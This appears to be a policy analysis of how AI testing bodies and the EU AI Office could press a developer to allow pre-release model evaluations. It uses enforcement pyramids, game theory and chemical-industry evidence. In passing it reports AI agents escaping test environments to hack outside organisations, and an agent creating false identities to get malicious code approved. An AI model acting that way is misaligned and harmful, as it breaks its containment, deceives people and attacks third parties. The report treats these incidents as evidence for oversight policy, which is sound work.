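Larch has good reason to expect AISI to return. AISI exists to examine frontier models, so a permanent break would defeat AISI's purpose and leave the public less safe. A threat of partial withdrawal would be easier to believe. For example, AISI could stop briefing Larch on new methods of attack while still accepting any model Larch offered for testing.

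If Larch still refuses, AISI and CAISI can do nothing more on their own authority. Neither has a binding power to stop Larch from releasing the model on the planned day.

### What the EU AI Office can do

If Larch also sells its models in the European Union, it must deal with the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models under the AI Act. The AI Office has had powers to enforce the Act's rules on these models since 2 August 2026. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes these powers as a sequence designed to escalate, which looks much like Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid.

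The AI Office starts by talking to developers. Developers' legal duties took effect in August 2025, a year before anyone could enforce them, and during that year officials held "technical compliance dialogues" with developers. The European Commission calls these dialogues "a first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. It says they will continue and that the AI Office may use its formal powers where the dialogues are not enough.

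If talking fails, the Commission can use Article 91 of the AI Act to demand the documents developers must keep and any other information it needs to check compliance. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and warn of the fines for a wrong, incomplete or misleading answer. The Commission might ask Larch, for example, how it assessed the model's hacking ability and who outside the company tested the model.

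Article 92 comes closest to what AISI and CAISI asked of Larch. It lets the AI Office evaluate a model when documents are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or when officials want to investigate a systemic risk. A systemic risk is roughly a danger of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. The AI Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing, and the developer must give them access.

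The Commission's detailed rules of July 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, list what that access may include. Evaluators can ask for the model weights, the source code, the computers that host the model and every level of access that the developer's employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. This goes well beyond anything in the published summary of CAISI's voluntary agreements.

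Under Article 93, the Commission can then require Larch to meet its duties or to reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has revealed. It can also restrict sales of the model, or have Larch withdraw or recall it. If Larch offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the matter. A firm that cooperates can therefore move back down the enforcement pyramid.

Article 101 allows fines of up to 3 per cent of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph gives a lower limit of 1 per cent for refusing information or access, but the official text applies the 3 per cent limit to these refusals too. Three per cent of a year's turnover is about 11 days' revenue. A two-week delay would probably cost Larch less than that, because its existing products would keep selling. If Larch were certain to pay the maximum fine, it would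 usually do better to accept the test.

But Larch could not be at all certain of that. The Commission must find that the company acted intentionally or negligently, send it preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply in writing. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Larch's new model might be on sale for months before the company paid anything.

If the Commission sees an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or certain other public interests, it can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It still needs evidence that, at first sight, the developer has broken the Act.

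#### Models that are still in development

It is unclear how much of this would help with a model that Larch has not yet released. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that the Commission can evaluate models before release. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 101 Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they go on the market. Larch could argue that its model is still in development until it launches.

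The AI Office can reasonably argue that some of its powers apply before a model is released. Developers must notify the Commission when they know that they are developing one of the most advanced models, so some duties begin before launch. The power to keep a model off the market also suggests that the Commission expects to act before at least some releases. However, these provisions do not give the Office a clear right to test an unreleased model on request.

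A similar argument has already arisen over two incidents from summer 2026. An OpenAI agent escaped from its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model reached the internet during testing and broke into the systems of three organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape in this way. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), lawyers doubted it because both incidents happened during testing. Others thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk. If the doubters are right, Larch could probably keep an unreleased model from the AI Office as well.

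The exemption would stop protecting the model the day Larch launched it in Europe, which would weaken Larch's position. Larch could avoid this by launching elsewhere first, but it would lose European sales until it entered Europe.

#### How the AI Office has used its powers

On 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers in Europe, called the office's earlier approach "very cooperative" in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). In October she listed external evaluation among their subjects, so the AI Office is already asking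 about the kind of testing that Larch refused.

The AI Office has also escalated in at least one dispute. OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave it documents about the summer's incidents, but it judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's account of the Euronews report. In November it sent further questions about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, as Uuk (2026) relayed in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. By early December the Commission had sent the two companies only requests for information and was assessing their replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open that month or in January.

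This is how a responsive regulator should behave, but it is too early to know how well it works. The Commission has not said whether its formal requests produced fuller answers than its polite ones. There is a little evidence about the year when developers had duties but faced no fines. *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that an AI Office official complained in March 2026 that the larger developers were hesitant to share information, including a summary of their training data that the Act already required. It also reported that some smaller developers had been more forthcoming. If the official was right, a legal duty without a penalty did not secure prompt cooperation from the companies that matter most.

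The Commission has also started to mention its heaviest sanctions. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases, as Cornelißen (2026) reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. A new regulator may need to remind firms of powers they have never seen it use, although Ayres and Braithwaite would rather keep such threats in the background.

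Developers may still doubt that the AI Office can carry out these threats. Christoph says the unit overseeing the most advanced models is small, and cites a recommendation that the AI Office have at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The closest precedent Christoph gives is the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of that law's main duties taking effect. None of the early cases under the law led to a fine in the first year, but Christoph thinks platforms began to take it more seriously once they saw the Commission investigating.

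In a November open letter, which Uuk summarised, campaigners, researchers and members of the European Parliament urged EU leaders to follow the information requests with "the full escalation ladder", including evaluations, fines and removal from the market. They also warned that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. The AI Office needs enough skilled staff to check those declarations, or Larch could satisfy it with a well-written document.

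### American sanctions outside CAISI

CAISI cannot punish Larch, but the government it belongs to can seriously harm a developer. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) relays a CNBC report that in July 2026 the Trump administration was deciding which organisations could use certain new models. Anthropic had previously chosen who could use Mythos, its cybersecurity model, through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had a similar scheme called Daybreak. Both companies now needed the government to approve their lists of partners. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed.

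A government that chooses a product's customers has nearly the power to stop the product's release. If officials disliked Larch's refusal, they could approve its customers slowly or not at all, and Larch might never learn whether the refusal was the reason.

The Pentagon went further with Anthropic and designated it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might endanger military systems. According to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, 2026), Anthropic had sought assurances that the government would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept any restrictions. A federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one in September 2026, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

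The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explained in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority had accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. But a month earlier, in a case about a parallel designation under another law, a federal court in California had found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech.

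These powers are severe enough for the peak of an enforcement pyramid, but they do not make up a whole pyramid. Ayres and Braithwaite want an agency to try milder sanctions first, but CAISI has no fines or formal warnings to use before the White House or the Pentagon steps in. Ayres and Braithwaite also want firms to know what will bring a heavier sanction. Larch cannot look up what would happen if it refused CAISI, and even the courts have disagreed about what the government may do to Anthropic.

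The greater weakness is that neither action punished a developer for refusing a test. The Pentagon acted because Anthropic wanted limits on how the government used its models. The approval of partner lists applied to two developers at once, regardless of what either had done for CAISI. In the repeated game, the threat of a tough response works because the firm can avoid it by complying. If Larch might be designated a risk even when it cooperates with CAISI, cooperating protects it much less.

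Suppose Larch would lose 100 points if it were designated. If refusing the test raised the chance of designation from 5 to 25 per cent, the threat would be worth 20 points to CAISI. If refusing raised the chance only from 5 to 6 per cent, the threat would be worth 1 point, even though the sanction was just as severe. A government that punishes developers for many unrelated reasons can therefore frighten them badly and still give them little reason to accept tests.

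Larch might still give CAISI access out of fear. After seeing what happened to Anthropic, Larch's managers might decide to please the government wherever they can, and allowing a two-week test is a fairly easy way to do so. But they would be trying to please the White House, which might care more about other things. If the White House lost interest in testing, Larch would have less reason to cooperate with CAISI.

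### Networked escalation

Networked escalation, in which a weak regulator enlists other organisations, could help a testing body that has no sanctions of its own. Braithwaite, who credits the idea to his colleague Peter Drahos, accepts that responsive regulation needs "a big stick" at the peak of the enforcement pyramid and that many poor countries cannot afford one.

In his version of the pyramid, the state first lets an industry regulate itself. If that fails, it enlists two partners, such as a professional body and a campaigning group. If they fail, it enlists two more, and so on. A campaigning group can use the same method. Braithwaite imagines a local human rights organisation that begins by naming and shaming an abuser, then brings in Human Rights Watch and sympathetic embassies, and later United Nations agencies and investigative journalists. Each partner may be weak, but the abuser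 finds it harder to ignore all of them.

Braithwaite had poor countries in mind, but Abbott and Snidal describe similar conditions in international regulation, where several public and private bodies share a problem and none has much authority, information or power to punish. In related work they call it "orchestration" when an international organisation works through willing intermediaries instead of giving orders. AISI is part of a wealthy state, but its position is rather like an international organisation's, because most of the companies it wants to test are based abroad.

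AISI could therefore increase publicity in steps. It might first tell Larch's large business customers, in general terms, what a responsible buyer should ask about testing. It could then brief independent researchers and publicly name the models it had not seen. Braithwaite notes that credit rating agencies had become a threat to companies with serious environmental and ethical risks, because a lower rating makes borrowing more expensive. Insurers and lenders could put similar pressure on Larch if they saw an untested model as a financial risk.

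#### Government purchasing

A government can set conditions as a customer that its testing body has no power to impose. British departments could first prefer models that AISI had tested, then require such tests for sensitive work, and finally stop buying from a developer that kept refusing. Unlike the Pentagon's designation, these steps would be gradual and would depend on whether the developer accepted tests. They would also be easy to reverse once Larch cooperated. But the British government probably buys too little from any one developer for the loss of its business to outweigh the benefits of an early worldwide launch. The US government is a much more important customer, though CAISI would need other agencies to agree to the policy.

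Purchasing also gives the company's employees a role. Braithwaite describes American lawsuits in which whistleblowers sue firms for making false claims to the government and receive a share of the money recovered. Such cases had recovered more than $12 billion since Congress revised the law in 1986. If Larch told a federal customer that outside experts had tested its model when they had not, an employee might be able to bring such a case. There would be no false claim to expose if Larch openly admitted refusing the test.

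#### Other regulators

A regulator with its own law to enforce does not need Larch's consent to investigate. In January 2026, the European Commission could not yet fine anyone under the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, but it used the Digital Services Act to open an investigation into X over its AI tool Grok. Users had found manipulated sexual images on the platform, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Regulators of data protection, consumer safety or banking could also question Larch about harms within their remits, and AISI could help them with technical evidence. Most would have to wait until the model was in use.

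The AI Office could act sooner. AISI already has a connection to it because Britain and the EU both belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which develops shared testing methods. AISI could tell the AI Office that Larch had refused, and the AI Office could send Larch its own questions. But AISI might learn little from the answers, because EU rules protect business secrets that the Commission obtains in its proceedings.

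The AI Office has meanwhile been building its own network. The Commission's press release, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), announced a secure channel for whistleblowers who work with AI developers, and another for companies that build products on the developers' models. Through these channels, Larch's engineers and customers could tell the AI Office about a danger that Larch's managers had not mentioned. A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts also supports the AI Office and can issue an alert under Article 90 that leads to an evaluation.

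#### State laws

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, may give CAISI another way to put pressure on developers. It requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that summarises their risk assessments and states the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

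SB 53 does not require Larch to accept a government test. But if Larch promised one in its published plan, refusing CAISI could put the company in breach of the law. Even without such a promise, Larch would have to describe the role of outside evaluators in its report, and readers could judge for themselves. Larch could make the report look better by hiring a private evaluator. The maximum penalty is tiny compared with the revenue from a major launch, so the law would work mainly by making Larch's conduct known to customers and journalists.

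#### Limits of the network

Braithwaite warns that only an organisation with many connections can escalate in this way. AISI has some, including its place in government and its contacts with testers abroad. CAISI has much less freedom to choose allies. Its mandate includes opposing burdensome foreign regulation, so it could hardly ask the AI Office to investigate Larch.

Networked escalation is also slow. Larch plans to launch in three weeks, and AISI could easily spend that long persuading a single government department to change what it buys. Escalation is therefore more likely to affect Larch's next model than this one, but it may still be useful because Larch must consider how customers and regulators will treat it in later rounds.

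Larch can also look for allies. Braithwaite expects companies to respond to a regulator's network with lawsuits, industry associations and friendly politicians, and he regards this as a healthy check when the two sides are fairly evenly matched. A British testing body and a large American developer may not be evenly matched. If the White House objects to British testing again, this time at Larch's request, AISI will face a much stronger opponent than the company alone.

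### Whose aims a borrowed sanction serves

A testing body that relies on someone else to impose sanctions also depends on that party's reasons for imposing them. In one of Braithwaite's examples, governments of poor countries often rely on foreign officials to enforce patents and copyrights. Those officials help because companies from their own countries profit from it, and they may be much less interested in a local problem that costs those companies nothing.

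AISI and CAISI would have the same difficulty. A purchasing department wants good software at a low price, and it may buy Larch's model because it is the best available. California's attorney general can punish a false report but has no reason to care whether CAISI received two weeks of access or two days. The Pentagon may want the opposite of what safety testers want. It punished Anthropic in a dispute over limits the company sought on the use of its models, and a developer could conclude that caution invites punishment.

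Braithwaite argues that powerful organisations disagree with one another, so a weak organisation can often find a strong ally whose interests match its own on a particular question. The AI Office is the most promising ally for AISI, because the Office's first requests already covered external evaluation and it has the legal power to demand a model. But the Office would choose which developers to pursue, and it would look first at risks to the EU.

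Borrowed sanctions also make it harder to forgive a firm that later cooperates. If Larch eventually handed over the model, AISI could thank the company and resume normal relations, but it could not withdraw a newspaper story, end a European investigation or persuade the Pentagon to lift a designation. Larch's managers would know this, so they would have less to gain by letting the testers in once those penalties had begun.

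## The threat of legislation in place of a sanction

A government can also give developers a reason to keep voluntary testing going by letting them think that it might make testing compulsory if the voluntary system breaks down. This threat could stand in for the missing top of the enforcement pyramid. Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid for whole industries relies on a similar threat of stricter rules. AISI would also find this threat easier to direct than a borrowed sanction, because the department that runs it would draft the bill.

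### How a possible law can sustain an agreement

*Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Segerson and Miceli, 1998) presents an economic model of a regulator that wants less pollution but has no law to enforce. As Segerson and Wu (2006) describe the model, the regulator negotiates with one firm or an industry representative over how much to cut. If the talks fail, the legislature may impose a law. The firm therefore compares the cost of an agreement with the cost of the law multiplied by the chance that it will pass.

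Suppose a law would make a factory cut its pollution by 10 tonnes at a cost of £1m a tonne, and that without an agreement the law has a 50 per cent chance of passing. The factory's expected cost is then £5m. If it could choose its own methods, each tonne would cost only £0.8m, so it would agree to cut up to 6.25 tonnes. Without an agreement, the regulator can expect a cut of 5 tonnes. Any agreement between 5 and 6.25 tonnes is therefore better for both sides, and where they settle depends on their relative bargaining power. If the chance of a law rises to 80 per cent, the range moves up to between 8 and 10 tonnes, and the factory might agree to everything the law would have required.

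In their working paper *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997), Segerson and Miceli reached the same results in general form. They found that a regulator and a single firm can always reach an agreement that benefits both, and that a more probable law generally leads to a larger cut in pollution. If the law is probable enough, the agreement may produce the cut that is best for society, though this is not guaranteed.

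### A version for access to models

In the pollution model, an agreement removes the threat of legislation. But Parliament can still legislate after a developer lets AISI test its AI model, so the developer cares about how much its cooperation lowers the chance of a law.

Let A be what access costs the developer in staff time, delay and the risk of leaks, and let B be what it gets in return, such as a warning about a flaw it had missed. A law that made testing compulsory, or a mandate, would cost it M. If the developer refuses access, the chance of a mandate is p, and cooperation lowers that chance by d. Refusing then has an expected cost of pM, and cooperating has an expected cost of A − B + (p − d)M. Cooperating is at least as good when

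A − B ≤ dM.

If access costs the developer £6m and returns £2m in benefits, its net cost is £4m. If a mandate would cost £40m, cooperation is worthwhile only if it cuts the chance of a mandate by at least 10 percentage points (d ≥ 4/40). Suppose the developer thinks that a refusal would leave a 50 per cent chance of a mandate. Cutting that to 35 per cent would be worth £6m, more than the net cost, so the developer would hand over the model, but it would refuse if cooperation cut the chance only to 45 per cent, which would be worth £2m.

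The condition no longer includes p, the chance of a law. p still limits how far cooperation can reduce that chance, since a 5 per cent chance can't fall by 10 points. Within that limit, the threat of a likely law may give the developer less reason to cooperate than the threat of an unlikely one. A fall from 15 per cent to zero is worth £6m to the developer, while a fall from 90 to 88 per cent is worth £0.8m. If the developer thinks a law is certain whatever it does, or that ministers have ruled one out, the threat gives it no reason to cooperate.

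An exception arises if developers can influence what the law contains. Suppose a mandate is certain, but a developer on good terms with AISI could get a version that cost it £35m instead of £40m. Cooperation would then be worth £5m, enough to cover the net cost of access.

Laws also take time to pass. If the developer expects to bear the £40m cost of a mandate in three years, and values £1 next year at 90p today, that cost counts as about £29m today. Cooperation must then cut the chance of a mandate by nearly 14 percentage points to be worthwhile. As in the repeated game, an impatient developer has less reason to cooperate.

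### Free-riding among developers

A mandate would apply to all the leading developers, so when one developer's cooperation makes a mandate less likely, the others benefit too. A developer that benefits without giving access itself is free-riding.

Suppose five developers, all with the costs above, could together cut the chance of a mandate by 30 percentage points. That would be worth £12m to each of them, and cooperating costs each £4m, so each would be £8m better off if they all cooperated. But if they all have equal influence, each developer's cooperation cuts the chance by only 6 points, which is worth £2.4m to it. Each therefore does better by refusing, even when the other four cooperate, because it then gains £9.6m from their efforts instead of £8m. As a result, none of them cooperates.

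The outcome can be better if the threat depends on a target for the whole industry. Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, give an example with two firms that each emit 10 units of pollution and earn $100. The regulator wants to cut the total to 16 units, and will tax both firms at $4 a unit if they miss the target. The tax would leave each with $64. If they share the cut, each earns $96. If one firm makes the whole cut alone, it earns $84 while the other still earns $100. Each firm would prefer to leave the cut to the other, but a firm that expects the other to do nothing will make the cut itself, to earn $84 instead of $64. One firm therefore cuts its pollution, the other free-rides, and the industry meets the target.

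Parliament might similarly judge voluntary testing by whether most of the leading developers take part. Suppose the chance of a mandate falls by the full 30 points if at least three of the five cooperate, and does not fall otherwise. The table compares this with the case of equal influence, showing one developer's gain in millions of pounds relative to when nobody cooperates.

| Other developers cooperating | Equal influence: refuse | Equal influence: cooperate | Three needed: refuse | Three needed: cooperate |
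|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1.6 | 0 | −4 |
| 1 | 2.4 | 0.8 | 0 | −4 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 0 | 8 |
| 3 | 7.2 | 5.6 | 12 | 8 |
| 4 | 9.6 | 8 | 12 | 8 |

If each developer's cooperation has equal influence, refusing is always better for a developer. If Parliament instead needs three developers to cooperate, one that expects exactly two others to do so will join them. Once three are cooperating, none of the five has a reason to change its decision. But universal refusal can also last, because the first developer to offer access would pay £4m without changing the outcome.

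A government could try to get all five developers to agree by announcing that it would legislate if any one of them refused. Each developer would then know that the whole 30 points might depend on its decision. But a single developer that did not mind a law could refuse and so subject the others to one.

Free-riding probably does more harm in AI testing than in pollution control. In Dawson and Segerson's model, the firms that take part cut emissions further to make up for those that don't, so the industry still meets the regulator's target, though at a higher total cost. Developers cannot make up for one another. If three of five developers give AISI excellent access, it still learns nothing about the other two's models, and one of those may be the most dangerous.

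Real developers, though, differ in influence and costs. A company that would lose more than about £67m from a mandate would cooperate on its own, since reducing the chance of a mandate by even 6 percentage points would be worth more than £4m to it. Dawson and Segerson cite a 1997 European survey which found that small and medium-sized firms commonly free-rode on agreements made through trade associations. A famous developer's refusal might also alarm politicians far more than an obscure one's, giving the famous developer a stronger reason to cooperate.

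### Britain's promised AI law

British ministers have talked about a binding law since 2024, so developers have had some reason to expect one. For the threat to encourage access, developers also had to believe that their behaviour affected the likelihood of a law.

In February 2024 Peter Kyle, then in opposition, said a Labour government would legally require AI companies to share test data, according to Bird & Bird's *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*. Labour's manifesto for that summer's election promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", Computer Weekly reported. After winning, the party repeated the promise more cautiously in the King's Speech of 17 July, which sets out the government's planned laws, saying the government would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". The UK government's *The King's Speech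 2024* (2024) gives the names of bills for several of the other promises, but not for this one.

Labour made none of these promises to legislate conditional on developers' cooperation, so if developers believed them, d was zero. But developers may have doubted Labour's word and hoped that good behaviour would help make the bill a lower priority.

In November 2024 Kyle, then Technology Secretary, made it plainer that legislation did not depend on developers behaving badly. He told a Financial Times conference that the voluntary agreement on testing was "working, it's a good code", and that the bill would make such agreements legally binding (Slashdot's *UK Will Legislate Against AI Risks in Next Year, Pledges Kyle* carries an extract from the newspaper's report). *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year* (Hersey, 2024) reports that AISI's officials, who had tested 16 models in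 a year, thought legislation would make it easier to work with more companies. They did not treat it as a punishment either.

#### A law no stricter than the voluntary code

It soon became unclear whether the law would make testing compulsory. On 21 November 2024 the science minister, Lord Vallance, promised the House of Lords binding requirements on developers and a statutory footing for AISI, meaning an Act of Parliament would establish it. But when peers asked about mandatory safety testing, he said the voluntary model was "the correct one" (*Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)*, 2024, in Hansard, the official record of Parliament). The government also told a Commons committee that the statutory footing would strengthen AISI's "voluntary collaboration role" with developers, as summarised in SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science,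 Innovation and Technology Committee report*.

On 3 December Kyle assured the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that he was not changing the voluntary code and was "merely putting it on to a statutory footing" (*Work of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*, 2024). He added that he wanted the industry to hear this.

Kyle's assurance weakened the threat by reducing M, the cost of a mandate. If the law required only the access that developers already gave, it would cost them about what they already paid, a net £4m in the example. Cooperation would then be worthwhile only if it cut the chance of a mandate from 100 per cent to zero. A real mandate would probably cost somewhat more, because a developer could no longer refuse access when a launch was urgent, but a law that a minister has promised will change very little would still be a weak threat.

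Developers could not be sure what the code covered. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) relayed reports that the bill would make companies' existing safety commitments binding. The main ones were made by 16 companies at a summit in Seoul that year. The Seoul pledges the institute listed concern how companies assess and limit their own risks, and a developer could keep all of them without giving AISI a model.

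#### Delay

In a statement of 3 February 2025, the government still promised "highly targeted legislation" (Hansard, 2025). That winter, however, it delayed the bill until the summer at the earliest. Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months* attributed the repeated delays to fear of a backlash from the new American administration. It also reported that the bill would have required companies to give AISI their models for testing, which is hard to reconcile with what Vallance had told the Lords. A senior Labour source told the Guardian that there were "no hard proposals" about the bill's contents. The chance of a law was now falling because of politics in Washington, and it would have fallen just as far if a developer had done nothing.

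A case the next summer offered a small test of whether bad conduct would again raise the chance of legislation. In the Lords on 21 July 2025, Viscount Colville complained that Google had released its Gemini 2.5 model that March without a safety card, a document explaining who had tested the model and how. He said Google had promised such cards at the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park, and asked whether cases like this added to the pressure for compulsory testing. Vallance agreed that safety was important, but the government still promised a consultation and warned that it would be "very wrong to try to rush this" (Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025)). If Colville's account was right, a leading developer had broken a public promise without bringing legislation any closer.

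As of 17 November 2025, the government would not confirm when any AI bill might appear, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025). In a debate that December, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, pointed instead to existing laws on competition and online safety (Hansard's *AI Safety*, 2025). The King's Speech of 13 May 2026 did not include an AI bill (Jones, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*, 2026). The government had chosen to address AI through sector-specific reforms, according to DLA Piper's *The King's Speech 2026* (2026). Ministers did not present this as a reward for good conduct or say what would change their minds, so as far as developers could tell, a mandate had become unlikely whatever they did.

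#### Narayan's open door

In July 2026 Narayan told Parliament that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach, according to eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic then disclosed that summer's hacking incidents, and Paul Sandle of Reuters reported on 3 August that Britain would consider regulation if voluntary testing no longer did enough to protect the public. Narayan himself put it more loosely, saying that if it came to seem that regulation might help, "of course, we will look at it".

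This came closer to a conditional threat than anything Labour had offered before, because the government would legislate only if the voluntary system failed. But the condition was about protecting the public, and access is only part of that. A developer could give AISI everything it asked for and still face a law because another company's model had escaped. Narayan did not say how many refusals would count as failure, or what the law would then require. Developers could reasonably think that cooperation mattered a little, but they could not tell whether it was worth 2 points or 20.

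Legislation was still possible in September, when the government rejected a proposed ban on superintelligent AI but was "exploring" narrower measures, as Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*.

### What the model leaves out

The chances in the model are a developer's own beliefs, which nobody outside the company can observe, so the model is easy to fit to any outcome. If a developer gives access, one can say that it feared a law, and if it refuses, that it did not. A better test is whether access changes when the threat changes for an unrelated reason. The British bill's slow disappearance is a rough test of this kind, since fear of Washington seems to have caused much of the delay. In August 2026, nearly three months after a King's Speech without an AI bill, Narayan said AISI had pre-release access to almost every frontier model from Western companies.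 This suggests that the threat of a British law was not the main reason for access, and that developers found testing worthwhile or worried about something else. The threat may still have had some effect, because developers may never have believed the bill was dead.

Developers can also reduce the chance of a law by lobbying, without giving any access. *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* (Glachant, 2003) models the probability of legislation as the outcome of a lobbying contest. If a developer could cut the chance of a mandate by 10 percentage points with £3m of lobbying, it would spend £1m less than by giving access at a net cost of £4m. If lobbying made a law very unlikely, cooperation could do little to reduce the chance further.

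Cooperation may even make a law more likely, because testers find things that alarm people. In late July 2026 AISI ran 122 tests of agents using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents had internet access, and some of the developers' safeguards were turned off. AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions, according to eWEEK. In the worst case, an agent created false identities and tried to persuade someone to approve malicious code for a real software project. The attempt failed, but eWEEK cited the results as one reason the debate about compulsory testing had become more urgent. If a developer expects the testers' findings to raise the chance of a mandate by 5 points, cooperation costs it another £2m.

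The model also assumes that developers dislike regulation, but some do not. In the summer of 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, called for a dedicated body to oversee frontier AI, according to Faegre Drinker (2026). A law might suit a developer because it would impose the same delays on rivals or settle what the government expects. Vallance told the Lords in 2024 that industry leaders wanted some guidelines for clarity.

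The threat of legislation gives such a company a reason not to cooperate. Suppose a mandate would leave it £10m better off, and cooperating with AISI would make a mandate 10 percentage points less likely. Cooperation would then cost it an extra £1m in expectation. It would probably cooperate anyway, because a company that publicly asks for compulsory testing would look foolish if it refused a voluntary test.

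## Evidence from other industries on cooperation with and without sanctions

Economic models can show when a developer would gain by cooperating, and records from other industries show what firms did. Four American cases resemble the position of AISI and CAISI more closely than the Australian tests of the enforcement pyramid do. In three, the organisation seeking cooperation had little or no power to punish, and in the other, researchers compared firms under heavier and lighter enforcement.

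The cases bear on three hypotheses. The first is that firms reliably do costly things only if somebody can punish them for refusing. The second is that an organisation can manage without its own sanctions if another body holds them. The third is that private benefit is enough, so firms would cooperate even if nobody could punish them. The first two could both be true, but if the third is true, nobody needs to hold sanctions.

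### Responsible Care

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade body, responded in October 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt.

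The association's members promised to follow ten principles and six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. The codes specified what firms had to organise but not how much they had to achieve. One required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount, so a firm could comply by using less office paper. Each firm assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. A member of the association's board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association's policy was to expel firms that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never expelled one.

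*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether members of the Responsible Care programme cut pollution faster than other chemical firms. King and Lenox used the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database to which factories must report their emissions of toxic chemicals. Their data covered 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. Of these firms, 130 belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with those expected from a facility of its size in the same line of business.

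Firms with high emissions for their size and type were more likely to be members, and members then improved more slowly than similar non-members, by 0.045 standard deviations a year. When King and Lenox compared each firm with itself over time, to remove lasting differences between firms, the gap was no longer statistically significant. But this comparison relies on the few firms that joined or left after 1990. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about saying that the programme slowed its members down, but more confident that it had not made them improve faster than other firms.

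King and Lenox's before-and-after comparison suggests the same. From 1990, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rate rose by less than 2. This difference remained significant when they compared each firm with itself.

Both groups faced sanctions if they broke environmental law or failed to report their emissions, but members faced none for breaking their promise to do more than the law required. King and Lenox think some firms joined for the good name and then did little, because outsiders could not easily tell which members were making an effort.

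The main doubt is whether sanctions would have changed this, because King and Lenox had no similar programme with sanctions for comparison. Members may also have looked dirtier at first because they reported their emissions more carefully. The programme may have helped by drawing campaigners' attention to the firms outside it, in which case comparing members with those firms hides part of its effect. The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period.

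#### Outside certification

By 2002 the industry had replaced the old codes and introduced a compulsory security programme with third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005 every member of Responsible Care had to be certified by an outside body.

Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, used data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 to compare members' plants with others before and after certification was introduced, accounting for firms' choice to join. On average, certification had no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, used a similar method on 1,136 facilities and found no significant effect on accidents.

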